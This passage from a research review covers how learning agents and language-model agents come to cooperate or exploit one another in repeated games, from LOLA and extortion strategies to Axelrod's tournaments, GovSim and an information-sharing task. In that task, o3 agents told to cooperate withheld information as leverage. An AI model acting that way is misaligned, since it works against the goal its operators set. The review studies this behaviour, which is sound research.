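V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂.

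Here Δθ₂ is the next step Column will take if it follows its own payoff gradient, and η is Column's learning rate. This step depends on θ₁, so Row can influence it. If Row's reciprocity is 0.2, Column gives up 1 and gets back 0.4 for an extra cooperative move, so it learns to cooperate less. If Row's reciprocity is 0.8, Column gets back 1.6, so it learns to cooperate more. Row therefore has a selfish reason to reciprocate, which an independent learner would miss.

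*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that LOLA learners learn a strategy close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues found that this depended on each learner taking the other's learning step into account.

*COLA* (2022) tries to correct an inconsistency in LOLA. Each LOLA learner assumes that its opponent is a simple gradient follower, even when the opponent is another LOLA learner, so it doesn't account for the opponent's attempts to influence it. It was also unclear for several years why two LOLA learners would end up cooperating, since each tries to change the other only for its own benefit.

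### From extortion to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) compares naive learners with learning-aware agents. Naive learners adjust to their results after each batch of games. Learning-aware agents aim for the highest total reward over a long series of games and can see how their partners change during the series.

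Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive ones. An extortion strategy makes cooperating worthwhile for the other player but guarantees its user a fixed multiple of the other's gain. Suppose each cooperative move takes 1 point from the player who makes it and gives the other player 2. The extorter repays cooperation 80 per cent of the time and never cooperates after a defection. When the naive learner cooperates, it gives up 1 point and gets back 1.6 on average, so it gains 0.6 and learns to cooperate. The extorter gains 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, twice the learner's gain. Learning-aware agents discovered such strategies even when they started out always defecting.

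Meulemans and colleagues then let two trained extorters play each other, and both became cooperative. An extorter's reciprocity exceeds c/b, so the best reply to one is to cooperate more, and here each player faces an extorter. In the example, two players who each repay cooperation 80 per cent of the time but never forgive a defection will sink into mutual defection and earn nothing. If one of them starts forgiving one defection in ten, its average payoff rises from 0 to 0.14 a round, and the other's rises to 0.27. If both do so, each gets 0.33.

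The naive learners were essential to cooperation. Learning-aware agents that trained only with one another never escaped mutual defection, because none of them could watch a partner learn and so discover that reciprocating would change a partner's behaviour. In a mixed group, constant defection by everyone was no longer an equilibrium, because any agent could gain by extorting the naive learners. This gave the learning-aware agents a reason to switch from defection to extortion, and playing against one another then gave them a reason to switch from extortion to cooperation.

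This also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA learner imagines its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the opponent's actual strategy and takes one or two learning steps. The imagined opponent is therefore easy to influence but still close to the real one, which is also trying to extort. Meulemans and colleagues tested this by having LOLA learners look further ahead. Cooperation broke down because the imagined opponent had drifted too far from the real one and both learners kept trying to extort each other.

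In the mixed group, the learning-aware agents cooperate with one another but continue to exploit the naive ones, which still do better than they would under mutual defection. In a version with a fixed number of rounds, the learning-aware agents first teach naive partners to cooperate, then defect more towards the end, once there is little left to gain from teaching them.

The details of the learning rule mattered too. When Meulemans and colleagues kept the same neural network but replaced their rule with an earlier one that weighted present and future rewards incorrectly, the whole group defected.

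### Learning within a single game

Using two kinds of learner is somewhat artificial. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether one kind could fill both roles. They used networks that process the whole history of a game so far, so they can adapt to a partner during the game without changing their parameters. Training changes the parameters more slowly, over many games. Such an agent can be a naive learner within a game and an extorter across games.

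Each game lasted 100 rounds and used the payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1. A learner played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner received no information about which kind of partner it had. Weis and colleagues tried two training methods, the standard A2C and a new one in which the agent predicts how the game will continue, and ran each from 10 random starting points. They then removed one feature of the design at a time.

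| Training partners | Does the learner know who it is facing? | Outcome between learners |
|---|---|---|
| Half learners, half random fixed strategies | No | Cooperation |
| Half learners, half random fixed strategies | Yes | Mutual defection |
| Learners only | No | Mutual defection |

The failures all occur because the learners have no need to adapt during the game. A learner that only ever meets one other learner doesn't have to work out what sort of partner it has, and neither does a learner that already knows its partner's strategy. A learner that doesn't adapt can't be extorted, so cooperation can't develop from extortion.

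Weis and colleagues checked each stage separately. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to find the best reply to each within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a newcomer against it, and the newcomer learned to extort it. The newcomer earned about 0.9 a round with the new training method and about 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Finally, they paired two extorters. With the new method, both moved towards cooperation. With A2C they did so at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the starting point.

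Every game ended after exactly 100 rounds, and players who reason backward from a known last round should defect throughout. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds close enough to an endless game for networks as small as theirs. They may well be right, but the cooperation then depends partly on the learners being unable to exploit the ending, which more capable learners might be able to do.

### Populations and learning rates

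Both of these experiments rely on agents that can exploit the way others learn, but Wolfe and Plotkin found a route to cooperation that doesn't. They simulated 2,500 learners, each playing all the others and then shifting its p and q in whichever direction most improved its average payoff. When all had the same learning rate, the population ended up always defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, around the same average, it reached generous tit-for-tat, in which a player nearly always repays cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Average payoffs then came within about 0.1 per cent of what unconditional cooperators would have earned.

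At first cooperation declines in both populations, as the earlier calculation suggests. Fast learners soon stop cooperating altogether, while slow learners have hardly changed. Most players are now defecting, so a learner rarely gets the chance to repay cooperation, and its willingness to do so barely affects its payoff. In a population of pure defectors, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as the tendency to repay cooperation. Slow learners that began with a strong tendency to reciprocate therefore stop forgiving defection but remain willing to repay cooperation. Eventually there are enough of them that cooperation earns a higher payoff than defection, and the fast learners start cooperating too.

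The variation has to be there early. When Wolfe and Plotkin gave every learner the same low rate after forgiveness had collapsed, a population that had started with varied rates still reached cooperation. Introducing varied rates at that point didn't get a population that had started with uniform ones to cooperate.

Varied learning rates also make cooperation more durable. Generous tit-for-tat isn't strictly stable, because it gives a partner the same payoff whatever the partner does, so nothing immediately stops a drift towards exploitation. When Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed cooperative populations 500 times under each condition, the populations recovered every time if learning rates varied and never if they were uniform.

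These results depend on population size. Populations of 10 reached cooperation in only some runs, whereas outcomes in populations of 1,000 were almost entirely predictable from the payoffs and the spread of learning rates. Small random errors in learning can substitute for varied learning rates in a large population, but an isolated pair of learners with such errors still ended in mutual defection. The model also excludes strategies that depend on a player's own last move, and its learners calculate their payoff gradients exactly.

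A large population doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 learners on networks where each could play only its neighbours. The payoffs favoured cooperation more, with a benefit five times the sacrifice. Most of the densely connected networks still ended in nearly complete mutual defection, while cooperation was more common in sparse ones.

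Letting the learners choose their partners increased cooperation, but telling them who their partners were could reduce it. When learners saw only a partner's last move, adding the partner's identity reduced mutual cooperation to less than 30 per cent of interactions, because defectors could pick out unconditional cooperators and avoid those who retaliated. When they could also see the partner's last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation recovered to more than half of interactions. Recognition, which Trivedi and colleagues list among the conditions that favour cooperators, therefore helped defectors in this experiment unless it came with a reasonably long record of behaviour.

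### How much the future has to matter

Geng and colleagues worked out when cooperation is stable for learners, meaning that small changes in their estimates die away. Their test is whether every action in a strategy is strictly the best one for a player who discounts future rewards by a factor γ (called δ in the earlier discussion of repeated games).

For grim trigger, the condition is γ > c/b, which matches the earlier result for selfish players who reason perfectly. But a learner has to experiment, and a single experimental defection sets off permanent retaliation. Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, is more robust. It cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects if they made different ones. A player who defects against it gains c at once, then loses the benefit of one round of mutual cooperation, b − c, before cooperation resumes. This strategy is therefore stable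 only if γ(b − c) > c, or

γ > c/(b − c).

If the benefit is three times the cost, γ must exceed ½. If it is twice the cost, as in the experiments by Meulemans et al. and Weis et al., γ would have to exceed 1, so no learner that discounts the future could sustain the strategy. Tit-for-tat isn't stable under this test at all, because the best response to it is to always cooperate if γ is above c/b and to always defect if γ is below it.

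Cooperation between strangers requires reputations as well as patience. If players see a partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assume it is good, favouring partners with good reputations is stable when γq > c/b. If the benefit is twice the cost and γ = 0.9, players must see the reputation at least 56 per cent of the time.

In larger groups, a shared environment can take the place of reputation. Suppose each member of a group decides whether to pay into a fund that multiplies contributions by 3 and divides the result equally. Each member who doesn't pay makes the environment more likely to deteriorate, which lowers the multiplier to 1.5 until everyone contributes again. According to the formula that Geng and colleagues derive, cooperation is stable with γ = 0.9 only if the group has fewer than 3 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 4.35 members, which means at most four.

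Meeting these conditions doesn't ensure that learners will cooperate, because mutual defection is often stable too. In the simulations by Geng and colleagues, chance variation in the learners' experience sometimes made them switch between mutual defection and cooperation, and the switch came sooner when they learned from smaller samples. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners care about their average payoff over an endless game, which makes them as patient as players can be, yet they still defect when they all learn at the same speed.

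### Richer environments

Melting Pot is the best-known collection of more complicated tests. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), it contains more than 50 games and over 250 test scenarios, each combining a game with a group of pre-programmed players. Twenty-three teams entered a contest based on it. Research on learning-aware agents has covered very little of Melting Pot's range.

Meulemans and colleagues adapted the game CleanUp for two players. Agents earn rewards by picking apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to the other. An agent can also zap its opponent, freezing it for a while. Learning-aware agents that had trained in a mixed group earned more, zapped each other less and shared the cleaning more equally than agents trained with earlier methods. Naive agents paired with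 these learning-aware agents did more than their share of the cleaning, but earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the earlier methods.

Morri and colleagues used a similar game to test a different approach, in which one agent teaches another. The teaching agent learns a cooperative mode and a hostile mode. It estimates the reward it would expect in its partner's position, then adds this to its own expected reward in the cooperative mode and subtracts it in the hostile mode. It cooperates until it has lost more than a set amount because of its partner's moves, then turns hostile for a fixed number of rounds. The partner was trained with PPO to maximize only its own reward.

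| Game | Total for two PPO learners | Total for a PPO learner and the reciprocating agent | Total if both cooperate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

(In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, both players get the lower one, plus 2 for whoever named it and minus 2 for the other.)

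The same algorithm that always defected against its own copy learned to cooperate almost perfectly with a partner that reciprocated. Reciprocity was necessary, since an agent that stayed in its cooperative mode got only 0.7 a round in the prisoner's dilemma while its PPO partner got 3.7. But Morri and colleagues had built the reciprocity into the agent, along with a concern for its partner's reward, so the result doesn't show that two selfish learners will learn to cooperate with each other. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) leaves the same question open. Its experiments on cooperation between language-model agents included a prisoner's dilemma, but the researchers had changed one agent's payoffs so that it did best under mutual cooperation.

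In the apple game the benefit was much smaller. Two PPO learners earned a total of 14, a PPO learner and the reciprocating agent earned 16, and a PPO learner and the agent that never retaliated earned 18. The prisoner's dilemma would suggest the reverse order for the last two pairs. These differences may be due to chance, since each pair had only five runs and two of the three totals had a margin of about 5. Morri and colleagues think that retaliation helps less when the main difficulty is dividing up the work rather than resisting exploitation. Even this game has only two players on a grid of 20 squares, and each knows who is responsible for a dirty river. With ten players, an agent might retaliate against the wrong one.

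The small games therefore reliably show how a mechanism works, and the evidence for the main mechanisms is fairly strong because researchers removed one condition at a time. The games can't show how often such mechanisms will operate elsewhere. So far, self-interested learners have reached cooperation only under particular conditions, such as a suitable mix of partners, varied learning rates or a partner that already reciprocates. Learners don't have to care about each other under these conditions, and a designer doesn't have to add contracts or punishments, but in nearly every case a researcher had to set up the conditions.

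Some of the conditions may arise on their own. Wolfe and Plotkin note that people and animals differ in how fast they learn, although many copies of a single program might not. Weis and colleagues expect cooperation to emerge among large models trained on varied data, because these models already adapt to whatever they encounter. However, they tested only small networks, and the agents cooperated only when they had to infer whom they were playing.

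## Does exploitation pay against opponents who adapt?

The learning-aware agents that extorted naive learners had rediscovered a known kind of strategy. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proved that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix the relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. An extorter, who uses this power to claim the larger share, never scores less than an opponent but can still earn less than cooperators earn from one another.

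### Fixing the relation between two scores

Suppose Row chooses each move by looking only at the previous round. Her strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating: p₁ after both players cooperated, p₂ after only she did, p₃ after only Column did, and p₄ after both defected. Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the fractions of rounds in a long game that have these outcomes. Row then cooperates in a fraction v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. According to her own strategy, she also cooperates in a fraction p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ of them. In a long game the two must be equal, so

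(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.

Column can change the v's, but this equation will still hold. Row can therefore choose her probabilities so that the equation constrains the scores.

Suppose she wants to gain three times as much as Column, counting gains from the 1 that each gets under mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, Row's gains in the four outcomes are 2, −1, 4 and 0, and Column's are 2, 4, −1 and 0. Row's gain minus three times Column's is therefore −4, −13, 7 and 0. Row needs these numbers to average zero over the game, which they will if the four coefficients in the equation are proportional to them. Press and Dyson divide them by 26, which gives

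p₁ = 11/13, p₂ = 1/2, p₃ = 7/26, p₄ = 0.

Their own proof makes a determinant equal zero, so game theorists call these zero-determinant strategies.

If Column always defects, both players average 1. If Column always cooperates, Row cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 41/11, or about 3.73, while Column averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Row therefore gains 2.73 over the payoff of 1 and Column gains 0.91, a ratio of three to one. Column can earn more than 1 only by letting Row gain three times as much.

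Press and Dyson simulated an opponent who kept making small changes that raised its own score, while Row demanded a gain five times the opponent's. In every run, the opponent ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to Row's 3.94. Row gains less and less from increasing its demands, because its best score can never exceed 4.33, and the opponent's score falls towards 1, where it has no reason to cooperate.

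This control requires patience. A player who remembers only the last round can enforce the factor of three only if her discount factor is at least 9/13, or about 0.69, whereas grim trigger can sustain mutual cooperation at 0.5. Dimou and McAvoy (2025) proved in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* that looking more than one round back gives a player no further control over the scores. They also showed that tit-for-tat enforces exactly equal scores only in a game that never ends.

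### Beating each opponent and earning the most

When two extorters meet, each one's gain above a payoff of 1 has to be three times the other's. That is possible only if both gains are zero, so each gets 1, while two cooperators get 3 each.

Suppose extorters and unconditional cooperators meet at random. The first extorter earns 3.73 from everyone it meets, so others have a reason to copy it. But as extorters spread, they meet one another more often, and once they make up four-ninths of the population they earn no more than the cooperators do. Extortion survives in this population, but extorters and cooperators both average about 2.52, which is less than they would earn if nobody extorted.

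Cooperators who retaliate can keep extorters out. Tit-for-tat equalises the two players' scores, while the extorter's strategy makes its gain above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, three times its opponent's. Both conditions hold only if neither player gains anything, so each gets 1. A lone extorter in a tit-for-tat population therefore earns 1, while the tit-for-tat players earn 3 from one another.

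*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) gives an even clearer example, using a zero-determinant strategy that holds any opponent's score at 2. This strategy beats win-stay, lose-shift by 2.45 to 2, but its copies also hold each other to 2, while copies of win-stay, lose-shift earn 3 from each other. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore earns more in any mixture of the two. In the paper's calculations, it drove the zero-determinant strategy to extinction even when starting with only a tenth of the population.

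Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied generous zero-determinant strategies, the opposite of extortionate ones, in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. If the players' scores fall short of the mutual cooperation score, a generous strategy ensures that its user's score falls short by more. One such strategy always cooperates after its opponent has cooperated. After the opponent defects, it cooperates 2 times in 11 if it had cooperated itself, and 4 times in 11 if both had defected. Its average score then always falls short of 3, the score for mutual cooperation, by three times as much as its opponent's. The equations for generous and extortionate strategies give the following average scores.

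| Score of | Against an extorter | Against a generous player | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extorter | 1 | 2.5 | 3.73 | 1 |
| Generous player | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.69 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1.91 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Constant defector | 1 | 2.23 | 5 | 1 |

When an extorter plays a generous player, the extorter scores 2.5 and the generous player 1.5. But two extorters score only 1 each, while two generous players score 3 each. A generous player therefore scores more than an extorter would against either type of opponent, so in a large population of the two, generous players score more whatever the proportions.

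Extortion can still pay in small groups, because a player doesn't meet itself. With only two players, the extorter meets only the player it beats. A lone extorter among generous players earns more than they do in a group of three, the same in a group of four, and less in any larger group. Stewart and Plotkin report that extortion succeeds only in very small populations. In their simulations, populations of 100 that began with extortion evolved towards generosity. When they allowed every strategy based on the previous round, larger populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

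A strategy can also be too generous. Stewart and Plotkin calculate that in a large population a generous strategy resists every rival only if its opponents' shortfall is at least about half its own. The strategy in the table fails this test because its opponents' shortfall is only a third of its own. Selection could favour a rival that defects against generous players but cooperates with its own kind.

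Recognition can also help extorters succeed. If extorters could identify one another and cooperate, they would get 3 from one another and 3.73 from unconditional cooperators. Unconditional cooperators would get 1.91 from extorters and 3 from one another. The extorters would take over, and would then have nobody left to extort. Adami and Hintze expect any such advantage to be brief, because rivals would evolve ways to defeat the recognition. Still, when Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) trained strategies to survive in evolving populations, in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, some developed "handshakes", opening moves that identify their own kind.

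### People against extorting programs

In Press and Dyson's account, an opponent who only adjusts its play to raise its own score will give in to extortion. An opponent who realises that the extorter might change its terms can refuse to cooperate. Refusing lowers both players' scores, but the extorter loses three times as much, so it may offer better terms. Refusing achieves nothing if the extorter has left its strategy running and is no longer watching.

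Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 German biology students each play 60 rounds against a program, without telling them what they were playing against. The programs were strongly or mildly extortionate, or strongly or mildly generous. The payoffs were the standard ones at ten cents a point, according to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, a later analysis of the same data. Each student would have earned most by cooperating in every round, whichever program they faced.

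The extorting programs outscored their opponents, as the theory predicts, but averaged only 1.92 points a round in the strong version and 2.08 in the mild one. The generous programs averaged 2.37 and 2.35. The strong extorter would have averaged close to 3.73 if students had given in, but students cooperated with extorters in only 34 per cent of rounds, compared with 68 per cent for generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program. When a student cooperated 10 per cent less often with a strong extorter, it cost the student 1.1 cents a round and the extorter 2.9 cents. More than half of the students said they cared about equality, which suggests that many withheld cooperation on purpose. They may also have had too little time to discover that cooperating would earn them more.

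*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested both explanations with 256 students and the same two strong programs. Only some students knew they were playing a computer, and games lasted either 60 or 500 rounds.

When people didn't know they were playing a program, the generous program earned more than the extorter in short games and led by even more in long ones, so extra time alone didn't help the extorter. When people did know, the two programs did about equally well over 60 rounds, but over 500 the extorter averaged 2.94 and the generous program 2.26. People's cooperation with the extorter rose from 56 per cent in the first hundred rounds to 76 per cent in the last hundred. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. People may also see little point in punishing a machine whose behaviour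 they don't expect to change.

Even in these favourable conditions, extortion was hardly better than mutual cooperation, which gives 3 per round. The extorter averaged less than that for several hundred rounds before averaging 3.13 over the last 60.

People have also tried to extort one another in experiments. In D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, this worked only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, trying to extort destroyed cooperation. Power over the partner also matters, because partners who can be replaced have less freedom to refuse. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 players who could have their partners replaced chose to extort. They earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't, and their partners earned 16.1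 instead of 22.1. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paid a bonus to whoever finished ahead, which rewards what extortion does best. Extorters then held out against their partners' resistance until the partners gave in.

### Axelrod's tournament, run again

The best-known evidence that cooperation succeeds in a mixed population comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Around 1980 he invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program played every other, a copy of itself and one that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63, even though it can never outscore its opponent in a match. Axelrod credited its success to being nice (never defecting first), quick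 to retaliate, forgiving, simple and not envious.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original Fortran programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times before changing the set of entrants. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of those runs. A related but more elaborate strategy by Otto Borufsen, which checked for signs that an opponent was random or hostile, won another 31 per cent. With different random numbers, Axelrod might have announced a different winner.

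| Field | Average cooperation | Winner | Tit-for-tat's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 63 strategies | 75% | Tit-for-tat, with 2.88 a round | 1st |
| The same, with 1% of moves flipped by accident | 65% | A strategy that cooperates 61% of the time | Below 10th |
| Original strategies plus an earlier field that included extorters | 73% | A generous zero-determinant strategy, with 2.83 | 4th |
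| 272 strategies | 63% | A trained strategy, with 2.80 | Below 16th |

Adding the extorters hardly reduced cooperation, because most programs in the field still cooperated with one another and retaliated against defectors. Many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament and had designed their programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. The field of 272 strategies was less cooperative. Computer-trained strategies took 11 of its top 16 places, and Knight and colleagues think that exploiting weak opponents contributed to their success.

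Unlike Press and Dyson's extorters, these trained strategies treat different opponents differently. In a field of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, an extorter earns 3.73 from each cooperator but only 1 from each tit-for-tat player, so it does better than tit-for-tat only if at least 73 per cent of the field are unconditional cooperators. Suppose another strategy can tell the two apart, gets 5 by always defecting against cooperators, and loses 0.05 a round while testing each tit-for-tat player. It does better than tit-for-tat even if only one opponent in 40 is an unconditional cooperator.

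The winner in the large field still cooperated 76 per cent of the time, more than the average entrant, and the top strategies cooperated strongly with one another. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had trained such strategies against more than 170 opponents, many of them well known, so their success partly reflects knowledge of the field that a newcomer wouldn't have. In a larger study of 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, found none that did well everywhere.

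The tournaments also keep weak strategies in the field however badly they score. If the population evolved or its members learned, victims would become rarer or start to retaliate, and the exploiter would lose the points it gets from exploiting them. A tournament with a fixed field therefore favours exploitation more than a lasting relationship would, unless new victims keep arriving.

### Language models as players

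Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put language models into tournaments where scores changed the mix of players. Most of the seven tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two models. In each of five phases, every player played every other, then strategies with above-average scores gained copies and the others lost them. Before each move, a model received the standard payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after that round. Its instructions were to maximise its total score.

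The models nearly always survived, but their strategies differed. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models cooperated more, which worked badly when opponents were hostile, and in one tournament they died out along with nearly every player except Gemini. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which entered only the final tournament, was even more cooperative and the most forgiving, yet it did better than OpenAI's model when the two competed.

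Some of the hostile conditions left little room for cooperation. In one tournament, matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.25. Under the standard payoffs, mutual cooperation can be sustained only if the discount factor is at least 0.5, so trusting an opponent was a mistake in that tournament, whoever the opponents were. When the chance of ending was 10 per cent, the discount factor was 0.9 and trust could benefit a player.

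Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their main conditions only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between models. They also used small models that developers have since replaced, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company's models may change character from one version to the next. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation varies across companies and model generations. Its experiments included games in which each model faced the same 13 fixed strategies, ranging from unconditional cooperation to constant defection.

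A larger tournament gives more favourable results but is hard to rely on. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models against 240 classic strategies and report that they matched or beat the best of them. They report that their best model cooperated in 81 per cent of rounds against fixed strategies, and 67 per cent after an opponent changed strategy mid-game. But they don't name the model, and their comparison with people involved only ten participants. They also report an average score of 4.25, which is impossible unless it covers different rounds from the 81 per cent figure. With the standard payoffs, a player who cooperates in 81 per cent of rounds can average at most about 3.4, even if its opponent never defects.

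## How language-model agents behave in social dilemmas

In the tournaments above, language models played mostly against fixed programs. Other experiments put several language-model agents in one group and measure what the group achieves. A more capable model should be better at working out both what the group can gain by cooperating and what it could gain for itself by defecting. So far, capability has helped most where restraint is in every member's own long-term interest, while results in other settings conflict.

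### When helping costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed a game in which agents gain nothing by defecting. Ten agents, all copies of one model, spend twenty rounds on tasks that each require four out of 100 pieces of information. Each agent starts with some of the pieces, and a public directory shows who holds the rest. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks. Agents earn money only from the tasks they submit themselves. Sending is free and the sender keeps its copy, so answering a request neither raises nor lowers an agent's payoff. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

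Yadav and colleagues compared eight models from 2025 with a simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits at once. The program completes 204 tasks, which served as the ceiling. They then automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. The system made all the requests in one version and answered them all in the other, leaving agents to handle the other side and submit their tasks. Two further versions added step-by-step instructions or a bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task.

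| Model | No help | Requests automated | Answers automated | Step-by-step instructions | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 37% | 33% |
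| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 10% | 7% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the tasks, since it reached 95 per cent of the ceiling when the system answered requests. When its agents had to answer one another, they reached at most 17 per cent without the extra instructions or the bonus. Yadav and colleagues found language about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39 per cent of the private notes that o3 agents wrote before acting, and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Every agent had been told to cooperate, so none needed to bargain. Bargaining also hurt the o3 agents themselves, which finished about 3 tasks each on average, when full sharing would have given each of them 20.

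Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It shared readily but often failed to ask for what it needed.

The diagnosis is less certain for o3-mini, which did much worse with automated requests than with no help. Almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. Once the requests were automatic, its agents submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks for which they held all four pieces, down from 95 per cent. The number of incoming requests may have distracted them from their own work, in which case the low score doesn't measure unwillingness alone.

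The cause isn't clear from the remedies either. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect if it had been unwilling. But o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also consider unwilling, gained more from the step-by-step instructions. Those instructions explicitly order agents to send whatever others request, which can overcome reluctance as well as confusion. Hiding the other agents' earnings and each agent's own past notes doubled GPT-4.1-mini's very low output but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 per cent.

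Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation. Across eight models, the correlation between a model's output and its Chatbot Arena rating, which reflects how often people prefer its answers, was only 0.16. But eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The experiment does show that a capable model can cooperate poorly even when it loses nothing by helping.

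### Sharing a lake

In GovSim, a simulation of a shared resource, agents that show restraint give up some of what they could have taken. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave five agents a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

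If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the 50 tons that remain grow back to 100, and the group can catch 600 tons in a year. If each tries to catch 12 tons a month, the stock falls to 80 tons by the second month and 40 by the third, when the agents empty the lake after catching only 160 tons in total.

Piatti and colleagues ran this game and two equivalents, about grazing and river pollution, five times each for every model. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53 per cent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 per cent, GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent and GPT-4 in 7 per cent. Many smaller models exhausted it in the first month. Capability clearly helped. Much of the problem is foresight, since even a selfish agent does badly if the lake is fished out. Agents lasted longer when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Letting them talk reduced overuse by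 21 per cent.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight later models, though not the strongest of 2026, in a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent needs 7 tons a round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and drops out permanently if they run out. The survival rates therefore aren't comparable with those from 2024. With the lake at its full capacity of 100 tons, 21 of 40 groups lasted twelve rounds without losing an agent. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five of its runs, the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano in four, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none.

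GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect record may have little to do with foresight. Its agents averaged exactly 7 tons each, the stated minimum, so their total catch of 35 tons was well below the 50 tons that a full lake can replace. When Rehm let the lake's capacity shrink to 65 tons, so that a group had to save its early surplus to survive, all five of GPT-5.4 Mini's groups failed after eight rounds. Across all the models, only 2 of the 40 groups survived intact.

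In the harshest version, the lake could eventually feed only four of a group's five agents. Rehm let the agents write laws and vote on them, but only 1 group in 40 got through without starvation. Turning on extended reasoning raised this to 11. All 11 groups expelled members, but Rehm's measure still counts a group as intact if nobody starves. Starting groups with a 100-ton reserve also produced 11 successes, but 10 of those groups kept all five members.

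### Reasoning and free-riding

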